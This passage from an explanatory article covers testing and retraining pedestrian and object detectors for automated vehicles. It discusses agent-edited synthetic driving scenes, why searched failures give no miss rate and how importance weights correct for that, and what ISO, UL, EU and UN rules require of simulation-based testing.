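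1. Run the detector on the validation scenes, select the 75 with the lowest scores and list up to four weak categories for each, such as bicycles.
2. For each selected scene, find 16 training clips with a similar layout and similar motion of the camera car.
3. Let an agent, built on a GPT-6 model, edit the first frame of each clip. It can change the weather or insert objects, and it sees the result of each edit before choosing the next.
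4. Turn the edited frame into a six-camera video with a generative network.
5. Train the detector on the real data and all the synthetic videos so far, then evaluate it again.

After an image model draws an object, a vision-language model locates it in the picture, and the system fits the 3D box to it so that the label matches what was drawn. The feedback in step 3 also helps prevent false labels. When the agent had to plan all its edits in advance, without that feedback, the system accepted 117 of 1,248 attempted insertions even though the target area had not changed. Training on such images could teach the detector to report objects that aren't there.

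| Training data | Synthetic frames per real frame | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Real recordings only | 0 | 39.82 |
| Plus a synthetic copy of the training set | 0.94 | 41.89 |
| Plus targeted scenes, one round | 0.17 | 44.17 |
| Plus targeted scenes, three rounds | 0.48 | 45.98 |

Targeted scenes helped more than the synthetic copy did, with about half as many frames. They improved detection of bicycles, motorcycles and construction vehicles, the three categories with the fewest training examples, while the copy made bicycle detection worse. Most of the gain came in the first round. The next two rounds added 1.81 points when the agent could use a memory of which edits had worked and which had helped the detector, and 0.93 points without the memory.

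Yao and colleagues used the same 150 validation scenes to choose the weaknesses and to measure the improvement. The agent edited only training clips, so no validation image entered the training data. But the choice of targets and the agent's memory depended on validation results, while the synthetic copy did not. Some of the 4.09-point lead over the copy may therefore be specific to those 150 scenes.

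### A retrained detector needs a different test

A detector's old failures are a poor test of whether retraining improved it. Suppose a detector misses 20 of 1,000 pedestrians, and retraining only changes which 20 it misses. The retrained detector will find nearly all of the old 20, although it misses as many pedestrians as before.

Fresh images from the same generator remove this bias but leave another. If the generator always draws a slightly blurred edge around dark coats, the detector may learn to rely on that edge. It would then pass every new test from that generator but still miss real pedestrians in dark coats. Dreossi and colleagues deliberately took all their training and test images from one generator, with 35 roads and 36 cars. Their results show that retraining on failures works for that generator's images, but they don't show whether it helps on real roads.

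After retraining, the tester should run a new search with the same number of attempts and run the detector on scenes from a second generator. Real recordings are the most important check, provided they were not used for training or to choose targets. The old failures are still worth rerunning to see whether any have come back.

### Why a search gives no failure rate

The share of failing tests depends on how hard the tester searches. In experiments by Speth and colleagues, the same classifier failed on about 8% of images without a search and on 97% with the strongest search. Dreossi and colleagues found 103 failures in 10,000 random attempts, and 329 in the same detector when they concentrated on settings that were common among earlier failures.

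Suppose a pedestrian 40 metres ahead can appear in three kinds of scene. The tester draws scenes at random within each kind, but runs most of the 1,000 tests on the third because an earlier search showed that it is difficult for the detector.

| Kind of scene | Share on the road | True miss rate | Tests | Misses found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 94.9% | 0.1% | 100 | 0 |
| Dusk, light coat | 5% | 1% | 100 | 1 |
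| Low sun, dark coat | 0.1% | 40% | 800 | 320 |

The detector fails 321 of the 1,000 tests, or 32%. On the road, it misses

0.949 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.4 = 0.18%

of these pedestrians, so the failing share is more than 170 times too high.

The tester doesn't know the true miss rates, but can correct for the choice of tests by giving each failure the weight

w = p / q,

where p is the share of that kind of scene on the road and q is its share of the tests. A miss with low sun and a dark coat gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.8 = 0.00125, and one at dusk with a light coat gets 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5. The estimated miss rate is then (320 × 0.00125 + 1 × 0.5) / 1,000 = 0.09%.

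This estimate is much closer, but still only half the true rate. Daylight scenes are so common that they account for about half of all misses on the road, yet the 100 daylight tests found none. With so few tests, the daylight miss rate could be as high as 3%. Running 30,000 daylight tests would reveal about 30 misses, enough to estimate that rate to within roughly a third, but a search for failures avoids these ordinary scenes.

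The weights also require p, so somebody would have to measure how often pedestrians in dark coats cross in front of a low sun. If the true share is 1% instead of 0.1%, the miss rate on the road triples to 0.54%. For gradient and evolutionary searches, q is usually unknown too, because they push scenes towards failure instead of drawing them from a fixed distribution. The tester can still use such a search to find the difficult kinds of scene, then sample at random within each. Even then, the result is a miss rate for generated images, which may differ from the rate for real ones.

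One valid failure found by search refutes the claim that a detector finds every pedestrian within 50 metres. It can't refute SMIRK's requirement to miss at most 7% of them, because that requirement limits a rate.

### What standards and regulators ask for

ISO 21448 is a safety standard for hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle has broken. It requires developers to look for triggering conditions, the circumstances in a scene that can set off hazardous behaviour. Hoss and colleagues describe its preliminary version, which called them triggering events and left open how to carry out perception tests. In the braking example, the dark coat and the low sun form a triggering condition. They expose a weakness in the detector, so the car fails to brake.

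Backward testing can find triggering conditions that no expert has listed. The standard separates hazardous scenarios into known and unknown, and each relevant failure moves a scenario from unknown to known. The number of failures found does not show how many hazardous scenarios are still unknown.

ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers the safety of AI components in road vehicles, including the data for training and testing them. Under UL 4600, a voluntary standard, manufacturers make a structured safety argument. In the draft that Hoss and colleagues reviewed, manufacturers need at least a false negative rate and a false positive rate to support the claim that perception works acceptably, and a list of failures from a search provides neither.

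Simulation has a limited role in type approval, the official check a vehicle model must pass before it can be sold. Under the European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles, the authority may not grant approval based on simulation alone and must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests. Manufacturers may use simulation for scenarios that are difficult to stage, but they must show it is valid for each scenario by comparing its results with physical tests.

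The regulation's credibility rules apply to the generator as well as the rest of the simulation. The manufacturer must choose measures for comparing simulation with reality; detection rate is one suggested example. It must also justify the difference it tolerates, estimate the uncertainty of the results and add safety margins where necessary. Suppose a detector first finds a pedestrian at 30 metres in simulation but at 27 metres in matching track tests. A reasonable margin would then subtract at least three metres from every simulated detection distance.

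*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added requirements for automated valet parking and left these credibility rules unchanged. In one of the new physical tests, the car must stop for the smallest road user it is designed to detect, placed, for example, behind a curve or at the bottom of a ramp. The authority may request additional scenarios, and backward testing could help it choose other positions for the road user.

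A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated vehicles on 24 June 2026 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). The rules require credible testing, using methods that include simulation, track tests and real-world tests (S&P Global, *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*). Under a proposal from the same month, manufacturers would document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). Regulators are also discussing whether virtual tests could replace physical ones in UN vehicle rules more generally. The open questions include credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins (GlobalAutoRegs).

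The EU regulation relies on vehicles in service for failure rates. Manufacturers must report safety-critical events without delay and submit yearly figures per hour of operation or per kilometre. The yearly report must also show that the system performs on the road as it did in the assessment before launch. A manufacturer that modifies the system because of a newly discovered scenario with an unreasonable risk must report and describe that scenario within a month. A tester can turn that report into a new scene description and search similar scenes for related failures.
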